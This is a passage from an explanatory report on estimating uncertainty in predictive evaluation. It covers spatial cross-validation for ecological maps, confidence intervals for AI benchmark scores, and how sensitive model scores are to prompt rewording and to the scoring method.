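4. For each version, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest training point. Keep the version whose distances are most like those in step 1.

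The procedure is therefore close to random cross-validation for an evenly sampled map and close to spatial cross-validation for a badly clustered one. In a test on an artificial variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 sampling points in each of five arrangements and 100 repetitions of each, the estimated errors were reasonably accurate in all five arrangements. The estimates were better when the distances matched more closely, and the mismatch explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the true errors.

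The results were weaker on the European biomass data from de Bruin and colleagues. The mismatch explained only 28% of the variation, and the method's estimates were too optimistic for strongly clustered points. One reason is that if all the points lie in a few tight clusters, no way of dividing them will produce a test at every distance found on the map.

Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) propose the name "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation" for such methods, including both matched folds and weighted errors. They repeated the Amazon simulation of Wadoux and colleagues 100 times with each of four sampling designs: random points, points missing from some areas, clustered points, and points that all lay outside the region to be mapped. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three designs. For the fourth, every form of cross-validation made the map look better than it was.

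Two of the three authors, Linnenbrink and Meyer, had helped to develop distance matching, so the trial was not neutral, although its test came from a critic of spatial cross-validation. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026) say in their review of the field, *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, that it is still unclear whether analysts should match distances on the ground or differences in the model's input variables.

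### The area of applicability

If the data contain nothing similar to part of the map, the remaining option is to make no claim about that part. Meyer and Pebesma object to the practice of reporting one accuracy figure for the whole world, because it hides any differences in accuracy between continents or climate zones. They want map-makers to grey out places whose input values are too unlike those in the training data. The places that remain are the model's "area of applicability".

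To find this area, the analyst measures how much each place on the map differs from the training data in input variables such as temperature, rainfall and slope. The analyst then applies the same measure to the held-out points in cross-validation to set a cut-off. Places beyond the cut-off lie outside the area because the test included no points that different from the training data.

The cross-validation method affects both the accuracy estimate and the area where that estimate holds, called the area of applicability. Random folds give a high estimate that holds only for a small area, because the held-out points closely resemble the training points. Spatial or matched folds give a lower estimate that holds for a larger area. In the 2026 simulation, the estimated error was closer to the true error when both were calculated only within the area of applicability.

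This check can only use the variables in the model. If biomass depends on past logging and the model has no data on logging, its predictions can be poor even for a place that resembles the sampled ones.

The model's own intervals are a poor substitute because they may not widen where data run out. Nowosad and colleagues warn that quantile regression forests, a common way of getting intervals from a random forest, do not give trustworthy intervals for conditions outside the training data. The forest's predictions there still come from the training values, and its trees may give similar predictions without data to support them.

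### What can be guaranteed

The evidence for weighting and matching comes mainly from simulations. In *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024) looked for a method with a mathematical guarantee. They required, at minimum, that the estimated error approach the true error at the places of interest as validation points fill the area more densely.

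They proved that the ordinary held-out average can fail even this. In the two-region example, ten million validation points in the same proportions would put a million in region B, but the average would still be 1.2 instead of 2.0.

An obvious alternative is to estimate the error at each place of interest from the nearest validation point. This can fail too. If the scientist cares about only one place, the estimate depends on a single noisy measurement, however many points she has. Burt and colleagues instead average over the *k* nearest points and choose *k* from the actual positions of the validation points and the places of interest. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

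$$L\rho_k + \Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\;\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

Here *L* is the fastest rate at which the average error can change with distance, and ρ*ₖ* is the greatest distance from any place of interest to its *k*-th nearest validation point. Δ is the largest possible error at a point, and ‖*w*‖₂ measures how unevenly the estimate relies on different points. For *N* equally weighted points, ‖*w*‖₂ is 1/√*N*. A larger *k* reduces the noise in the second term but increases the first term by including points from further away.

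Suppose errors cannot exceed 1 and change by at most 0.002 per kilometre, and the estimate uses 100 equally weighted points. The 95% bound on how wrong the error estimate can be is then 0.16 if ρ*ₖ* is 10 km and 0.54 if it is 200 km. Sparse validation data thus raise this bound, whether the model's error in that place is large or small.

Burt and colleagues proved that their method meets the minimum requirement, provided that the average error changes gradually across the map. The guarantee does not extend to places far from all validation data. Nor can analysts usually print the bound as an error bar, because they rarely know *L*. (To choose *k*, the authors simply set it to 1.)

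The new method did well but was not always the most accurate. It was accurate for wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, where both the held-out average and the single nearest point did badly. For January temperatures in five large US cities, the held-out average was slightly better in a partly simulated dataset with a known answer. With the real temperatures, the held-out average put one model's error at 0.83 ± 0.03°C, while the new method put it at 0.53°C. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The ±0.03 reflects only the scatter among weather stations across the country, not the possibility that the five cities differ from the average station.

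### When sparse regions have larger errors

In several of these studies, errors were larger where data were sparse. In central Africa, the biomass model performed worse the farther it was from its training data. In the European simulation, the errors usually varied less as sampling became denser.

The Egyptian groundwater study seems to offer the most direct support. Its 95% intervals were ±2.26 parts per thousand for the middle range of isotope values, which had 54 samples. They were wider at the two extremes, which had seven and about six samples, and widest in a gap that had only two. However, the data are sparse in certain ranges of isotope values, not in certain places, so a user cannot know in advance which range an untested well falls in. The intervals also show only how much the predictions of the forest's trees differ, and Mohamed and colleagues do not report their coverage. The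 intervals are probably too narrow. They averaged ±2.42 parts per thousand, but if the spatial R² of 0.50 refers to all samples together, the typical error is about 2 parts per thousand, which would require intervals of about ±4.

The pattern also has clear exceptions. In one of the European samples, the errors became more variable again at the highest sampling densities. The two most densely sampled patches, in Poland and Bulgaria, happened to be places where biomass changes a lot over short distances. *Ecological Dissimilarity Matters More Than Geographical Distance When Predicting Land Surface Indicators* reports that a model can do well in some regions without any training data, because those regions are ecologically similar to distant ones that have plenty.

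Error estimates can also be wrong where validation data are plentiful but training data are missing. Burt and colleagues trained a model to predict the prices of flats on 40,000 sales in England and Wales, all outside London, and then tested it on validation sales, 40% of which were in London. The held-out average greatly underestimated the error for London, because the model had never been trained on London prices and the other 60% of the validation sales were easier to predict. Cross-validation uses the same points for training and testing, so it is easy to confuse a shortage of training data with a shortage of validation data.

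Even if a sparse region is otherwise like the rest of the map, its inputs may be less accurate. For points without a rain gauge, the soil scientist uses a rainfall map interpolated from the gauges. If this map gives the best guess at each point, its errors add directly to the error in predicted carbon but, unlike noise in gauge readings, don't flatten the slope. If the map's error variance is 0.05 near a gauge and 0.8 far from one, then with the true slope of 1 and a residual variance of 0.25, the mean squared error for carbon is 0.30 near a gauge and 1.05 far from one. If all her soil samples come from near gauges but half the map is far from any gauge, the held-out error is 0.30, while the error over the whole map is 0.675, more than twice as large.

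Such errors can pass from map to map. Meyer and Pebesma describe global ecological maps that used a global soil map as an input. That soil map had itself used WorldClim, a set of interpolated climate maps. At each stage, the map-makers treated the earlier map's values as if they were true.

For *Mapping Atmospheric Moisture Climatologies across the Conterminous United States*, Daly, Smith and Olson (2015) had humidity measurements from only about 4,000 stations, few of them at high elevations, so they used temperature maps based on 16,000 stations to fill in the pattern. They also developed a way to include the uncertainty of the temperature maps in the total error of the humidity maps. This doesn't account for faults in the stations themselves. Some stood in irrigated fields, where the air is unusually humid, and they raised the mapped humidity many kilometres away, probably well beyond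 the irrigated land.

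## What do the usual error bars on AI benchmark scores cover?

The usual error bars on AI benchmark scores cover uncertainty from the choice of items and sometimes from variation between repeated runs. They leave out uncertainty from the prompt, the elicitation setup and the judge. These item-only intervals can understate even the uncertainty from the choice of items if evaluators overestimate the number of independent items or apply a large-sample formula to a small test.

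### Miller's formulas

Much current practice goes back to Miller, who adapted standard statistical formulas to benchmarks. The formula given earlier for right-or-wrong items is a special case of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2},$$

where *sᵢ* is the score on item *i* and *s̄* is the average score. This version also works for items with partial credit. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for partial-credit scores, which made some of its intervals too wide. For any given average, scores vary most when each one is either 0 or 1.

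Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about each passage, since a model that misunderstands a passage tends to lose several points at once. For such groups of items, or clusters, Miller uses

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i<j\text{ in }c} d_i\,d_j},$$

where *dᵢ* is the score on item *i* minus the average score. The added term sums over all pairs of items in the same cluster *c*. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. If they are always identical, each passage counts as a single item. Suppose the 400-item benchmark consists of five questions on each of 80 passages, and scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then rises from 2 to 3.5 points.

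Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

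Repeated runs need similar care. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so evaluators often ask each question *K* times. The variance of the average score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where *x* is the model's long-run success rate on an item and σ² is the variance of its score on that item from run to run. Repetition reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

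The evaluator should average the scores of the *K* answers to each item and then calculate the standard error from the *n* averages. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if each were a separate item. Suppose a model attempts each of a benchmark's 40 tasks ten times and succeeds in 320 of the 400 attempts. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 2 points, as it did for 400 separate items. But if the model always solves 32 of the tasks and never solves the other eight, the extra attempts add no information, and the standard error for new tasks is 6.3 points. A standard error of 2 points would be right only if all 40 tasks were equally hard for the model.

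Some evaluators remove the variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false version of the same example, the variance per item at zero temperature is 1/4, the same as for a single answer at normal temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the average score. When the model answers without writing out its reasoning, it is better to score the probability it gives to the correct answer.

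For comparing two models on the same items, Miller recommends a paired standard error:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. Suppose model A gets 320 of the 400 independent items right and model B gets 304, a difference of 4 points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and sets *r* to zero, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points, so B could be the better model. But the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same items. If A alone is right on 36 items and B alone on 20, *r* is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, which excludes zero. A reader with only the two published scores cannot do this calculation, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and correlations too.

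### Small benchmarks

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. But difficult benchmarks often have few items because experts have to write and check each one. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

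Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items per set, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual formula fell well short of its stated coverage on small tests. A direct calculation for their setup shows that a nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 50% of the time with three items, 77% with ten and 87% with 30.

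The usual interval fails most clearly when a model solves every task in a benchmark. If it solves all 30 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/30) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. An exact 95% interval runs from 88% to 100%. Its lower end is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of solving all 30 tasks, since 0.884³⁰ ≈ 0.025.

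| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 89–100% | 88–100% | 89–100% |
| 29 of 30 | 90–103% | 83–99% | 83–100% | 83–99% |
| 320 of 400 | 76–84% | 76–84% | 76–84% | 76–84% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the score. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely before updating on the results. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, never falls below its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

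The choice of interval matters for strong models on short tests. A model with a true success rate of 95% will solve all the tasks on a 30-task test about 21% of the time, and the usual interval will then miss the true rate. Overall, the usual interval contains the true rate 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in comparisons between two models, paired or unpaired. The clustered formula's coverage was also too low in tests of 10 to 300 items in clusters of five, because it estimates the variation between clusters from very few of them. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. This test favoured the Bayesian methods, because the simulated data came from the same distributions the methods assumed. When those assumptions were wrong, the Bayesian methods' coverage was generally no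 worse than that of the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of independent items.

### Layers of tasks and runs

Benchmarks for agents, which are models that act in steps and use tools, often have several layers. A test of computer use might include several apps, several scenarios in each app, several starting configurations for each scenario and several runs of each configuration. Evaluators often calculate intervals for such tests with the bootstrap. They draw results at random from their data, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, and then recalculate the score. They repeat both steps thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval.

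A bootstrap interval depends on which layers of the data are resampled. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), resampling only individual runs dramatically understates the uncertainty, because it misses the variation between scenarios and configurations. The paper's alternative, a hierarchical bootstrap, resamples scenarios within each app, then configurations within each scenario, then runs. The apps stay fixed, so the interval does not include uncertainty about how the agent would perform in other apps.

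*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a comparison from 2026, applied four methods to question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark:

| Method | How it treats groups of items |
|---|---|
| Simple interval | Ignores them |
| Item bootstrap | Ignores them and resamples single items |
| Cluster bootstrap | Resamples whole groups |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Estimates each group's performance and the variation between groups together |

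The two methods that ignore groups gave biased estimates of performance, which could lead evaluators to see significant differences between models where none exist. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates varied a lot with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model was the most stable, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

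Stable estimates do not guarantee good coverage, which researchers can measure only when they know the true value. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which makes them steadier even if a group really is unusual. The best evidence on coverage is still Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, which used invented clustered data.

Hierarchical models also have practical drawbacks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that these models can represent correlations between tasks that its bootstrap ignores, but they need more computation and require the analyst to specify prior beliefs about performance, which can be hard. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that averaging scores up through the layers is simple, but carrying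 their uncertainty through takes more care, especially when there are few tasks.

### What developers publish

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* observes that developers use these methods unevenly. Messing surveyed 13 prominent evaluations, of which ten were benchmarks and three were studies that used language models to label texts. Four of the benchmarks (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) report intervals that cover the sampling of items or votes. Five others, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and the programming test SWE-bench, report none. The technical paper for the tenth, the safety benchmark AILuminate, describes bounds based on its automatic judges' error rates, but the public leaderboard shows only a grade. None of the 13 includes prompt wording in its reported uncertainty.

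Even item-only intervals can change how people read a leaderboard. Messing cites the MT-Bench team's analysis of its 80-question benchmark, in which only 22.6% of model pairs had intervals that did not overlap. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions, the figure was 87.4%.

AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label, according to Arawjo (2026) in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. These bars are roughly 68% confidence intervals, about half as wide as 95% intervals. If the bars of two equally precise, independent scores just touch, the difference between the scores is 1.4 times its own standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. Arawjo found only one report that plotted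 95% intervals, by the evaluation group METR.

Arawjo discusses an Anthropic chart labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If this means that Anthropic resampled only the runs of each problem, the bars show how much the score would change if the model attempted the same problems again. They would understate how much it would change on a new set of problems.

The system cards that developers publish with new models now include 95% intervals, but not consistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives 95% intervals for several measures of the model's behaviour. Its main capabilities table gives averages, usually over five runs, without intervals.

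The card's text gives standard errors for two benchmarks of command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, they are 1.6 to 2 points. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of 660 attempts, and treating each attempt as a separate task gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The same calculation also matches the stated range for the other three models. Anthropic doesn't name its formula there, but a standard error this small would be correct for new tasks only if all 66 tasks were equally hard for the model.

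On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, the standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, far larger than the pooled formula would give. Anthropic attributes most of this uncertainty to the tasks. A given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 vary as much, its standard errors for new tasks should also be about 4 points.

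OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for how often the model resists a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Its tables for medical questions and workplace tasks give only point values. Several rates of harmful behaviour in the workplace table are 0.0%, for which the usual formula would give an interval of zero width. In a related test, the model never attacked a planted target, but OpenAI cautions in the text that a zero observed rate does not show that the model would respect every limit in real use.

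Launch announcements tend to emphasise differences between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports a 9-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, as in Anthropic's tests, an unpaired 95% interval for the lead runs from −2 to 20 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired interval would probably be narrower and might well exclude zero, but calculating it requires each model's result on every task.

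### What the intervals are valid for

An item-only interval is valid for new items of the same kind, with the same prompt, setup and judge, if it handles clusters, repeated runs and small samples correctly. This is enough for some decisions. For example, a developer checking whether a new model version beats the old one in an unchanged product needs only a paired interval of this type.

Items are "of the same kind" only if they were chosen in the same way, which was rarely at random. OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, for example, came from automated attackers instructed to defeat its earlier models, and OpenAI warns that those models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic. The intervals therefore apply to further prompts from similar attackers.

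The interval is also valid only if the developer did not choose which score to publish after seeing the results. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the intervals cover the uncertainty from sampling those votes. Messing cites a finding that Meta tested 27 private variants there before launching Llama 4 and published only the highest-scoring one. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. A nominal 95% interval around it would have contained the true value only about half the time.

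The interval also doesn't cover mistakes in the evaluation's setup. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

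## How much does rewording the prompt change a score?

Ordinary rewording usually changes a recent model's average score by less than five points, and often by less than one. Typos and odd formatting can lower it by much more. The very large effects in early studies came from weaker models and probably, in part, from scoring methods that failed to recognise correct answers. Even a one-point change matters on a large benchmark, where a confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions may be narrower than that.

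### Early findings

The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that are now obsolete. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes to prompt format alone: capitalization, spacing, separators such as colons, and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 classification tasks, it compared ten plausible formats drawn at random. The median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

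The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. In those cases, an evaluator who tested only one of the two formats and considered only the variation between items would have been confident in whichever model scored higher under that format.

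In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested about 5,000 paraphrases of instructions across 39 tasks and 20 models. On one task, a model ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and found that small changes could move a model by up to eight places. The major shifts came from changes to the order of the answer options, the symbols that label them and the scoring method, so we can learn little from this result about rewording.

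### Results for recent models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in many ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They tested two commercial models from 2025 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For five of the eight models, the table shows the average accuracy on the original prompts and the drop in percentage points under the most damaging change of each kind.

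| Model | Original accuracy | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding (quotation marks, spaces, line breaks) | Added text (such as a persona) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

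Paraphrasing had a comparatively small effect. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points, and two Llama models scored higher. When the prompts also contained worked examples, the open-weight models lost up to 4.3 points. Typos lowered scores more, but the test was harsh because the software gave each word a 50% chance of acquiring typos.

GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost about five points with all three paraphrasing methods. Wording may not be the whole reason, because adding spaces around punctuation also lowered its score by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 may be unusually sensitive to small changes in the text, or these runs may have differed from the original run in some other way. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so we can't tell from their data.

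A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. With paraphrases, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89, which for six models is equivalent to two or three swaps between neighbours. A stable ranking would not prove that the scores are stable. *AlienBench* (2026) points out that two wordings can rank models in the same order even if one raises every score.

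Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at individual questions as well as averages. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics and gave them to 13 models, which had to write their own answers. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. (Some of these changes were from a wrong answer to no answer, or the reverse.)

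Most of these changes cancel out in the average because Faghih and colleagues reworded each question separately, so rewording may lower the score on one question and raise it on another. An item-only interval already includes this variation, as well as variation between runs. It does not include the effect of a prompt template, the fixed text around every question, which can raise or lower all the scores together.

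Rewording each question separately can also shift the average in one direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored lower on the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This may be because the models had seen the original problems in training. Some paraphrases may also have changed the problem, since human annotators judged only 92–98% of the pairs they checked to be equivalent, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.0% to 89.7% when averaged over the paraphrases, but only to 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues used the most common result for each question. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern. However, they report that stricter checks on the paraphrases did not change their conclusions.

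### Reasoning models

Rewording the prompt can have very little effect on the scores of models that reason at length before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three different prompts. One was a plain question, one assigned the model the role of an expert and prescribed a method, and one demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, an equivalence test ruled out a difference larger than two points in every comparison between prompts.

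These two models were so close to 100% that their scores had little room to vary. But the accuracy of two small models in the same experiment, which scored between 56% and 64%, also varied by only 1.3 and 1.5 points across the prompts. Chance alone could easily produce that much variation with 1,037 questions, although Ku could not rule out a real difference of two points.

Ku's results also show that a short test can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. On a separate 77-question test, one of the small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

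Other recent checks had similar but less conclusive results. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, compared original and paraphrased versions of 50 cases. In one part of the test, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini change is a net difference of only four cases, which could be chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 rewritten prompts and found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models, but cautions that this result does not cover arbitrary rewording.

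Reasoning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, and by 2.4 points when Romanou and colleagues had it write out its reasoning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images how well a sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models were often more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family.

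### When the scorer causes the variation

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Many evaluations use a simple program to find the answer in the model's output, for example by reading the first letter. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without letting it write an answer. If a new prompt leads the model to express a correct answer differently, either method can mark it wrong.

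Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity to rewording in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and another model judged whether they matched the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

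Simple scoring programs do not always make results less stable. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Better scoring also does not always produce a stable ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it raised the rank correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50.

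A lenient judge could also make scores look stable by accepting wrong answers, so Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers from all 12 templates for a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. The human marks agreed closely with the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, so the models were not perfectly consistent even where their average scores were.

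In the multiple-choice comparison, switching to a judge changed both the scorer and what was scored, from option probabilities to written answers. A cleaner test scores the same outputs twice, as Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of 15 small open-weight models. Their scoring program read only the first character of each answer. When a prompt asked five of the models to reason first, their outputs began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and their average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 80% to 14%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Almost all of the drop came from the scorer, because accuracy rose to 76% when Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer", and to 81% when they instead had the models add a final letter to the reasoning they had already written.

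The main comparison excludes that prompt. It covers ten models and four other prompts, with 500 items per test. The spreads are still large and vary widely. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 3 points for one Qwen model and 92 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Model size did not reliably predict the spread on any of the five benchmarks.

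The 92-point spread probably reflects another scoring failure. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the worst prompt scored at most 8%, on a task where a confused model would get about 50% by guessing. A score that low suggests that the scoring program could not read most of the answers, which is plausible for a model trained to reason before it answers.

When a model is scored by the probability it gives each answer option, the score also depends on how the options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tried several wordings of each option on models with 70 to 120 billion parameters and kept the best one. Doing this only for the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, so a fair comparison has to reword the wrong options as well.

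Researchers can separate these causes if they keep the full outputs. They can re-score the outputs with a second method and have people check a sample, which shows how much of a change comes from the scorer. It also helps to count the unreadable answers for each prompt. Running the original prompt several times shows how much scores vary without rewording. Any score well below what guessing would produce is a warning sign.

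A faulty scorer makes a score uncertain, but the evaluator should repair the scorer rather than widen the error bar. The variation that remains after the repair comes from the model. In Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this variation had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the model.

### Estimating the spread over 100 templates

Testing every item with 100 templates costs 100 times as much as a normal evaluation. PromptEval, a method from 2024 by Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the results from a small fraction of the possible answers. For a benchmark of 400 items and a budget of two normal evaluations, or 800 answers, it works as follows:

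1. List the 100 templates. Together with the 400 items, they make 40,000 possible combinations.
2. Choose 800 combinations so that each template gets about eight items and each item gets about two templates. Run the model on these and score the answers.
3. Fit a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how favourable the template is and how difficult the item is.
4. Use this model to predict the results for the 39,200 combinations that nobody ran.
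5. For each template, combine the observed and predicted results into an estimated score.
6. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

The formula in step 3 comes from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where θ*ᵢ* measures how favourable template *i* is and β*ⱼ* how difficult item *j* is. This allows for the fact that some templates happen to get easier items than others. Without the formula, the evaluator would have only a plain average of eight answers per template, with a standard error of about 14 points at 80% accuracy.

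Eight answers are also too few to estimate each θ*ᵢ* precisely on its own. The better versions of PromptEval therefore calculate θ*ᵢ* from features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of its text, so that answers to one template help estimate θ for similar templates. The formula has no term for a template that helps on some items and hurts on others. Polo and colleagues proved that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and items grow, if the formula is correct.

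All versions of PromptEval did much better than plain averages in the paper's experiments. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers, while estimating the extreme quantiles took more. One application varied the instructions given to a judge instead of those given to the tested model. With about 2% of the possible answers, PromptEval's average error in the quantiles for one model was 1.3 points, compared with 6.6 for plain averages.

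If the 5% quantile is 74 and the 95% quantile is 83, about nine in ten templates on the list score between 74 and 83 on these items. Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. The range from 74 to 83 is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items and does not show how precisely the evaluator knows the average over templates.

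Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open-weight models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the gap was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template.

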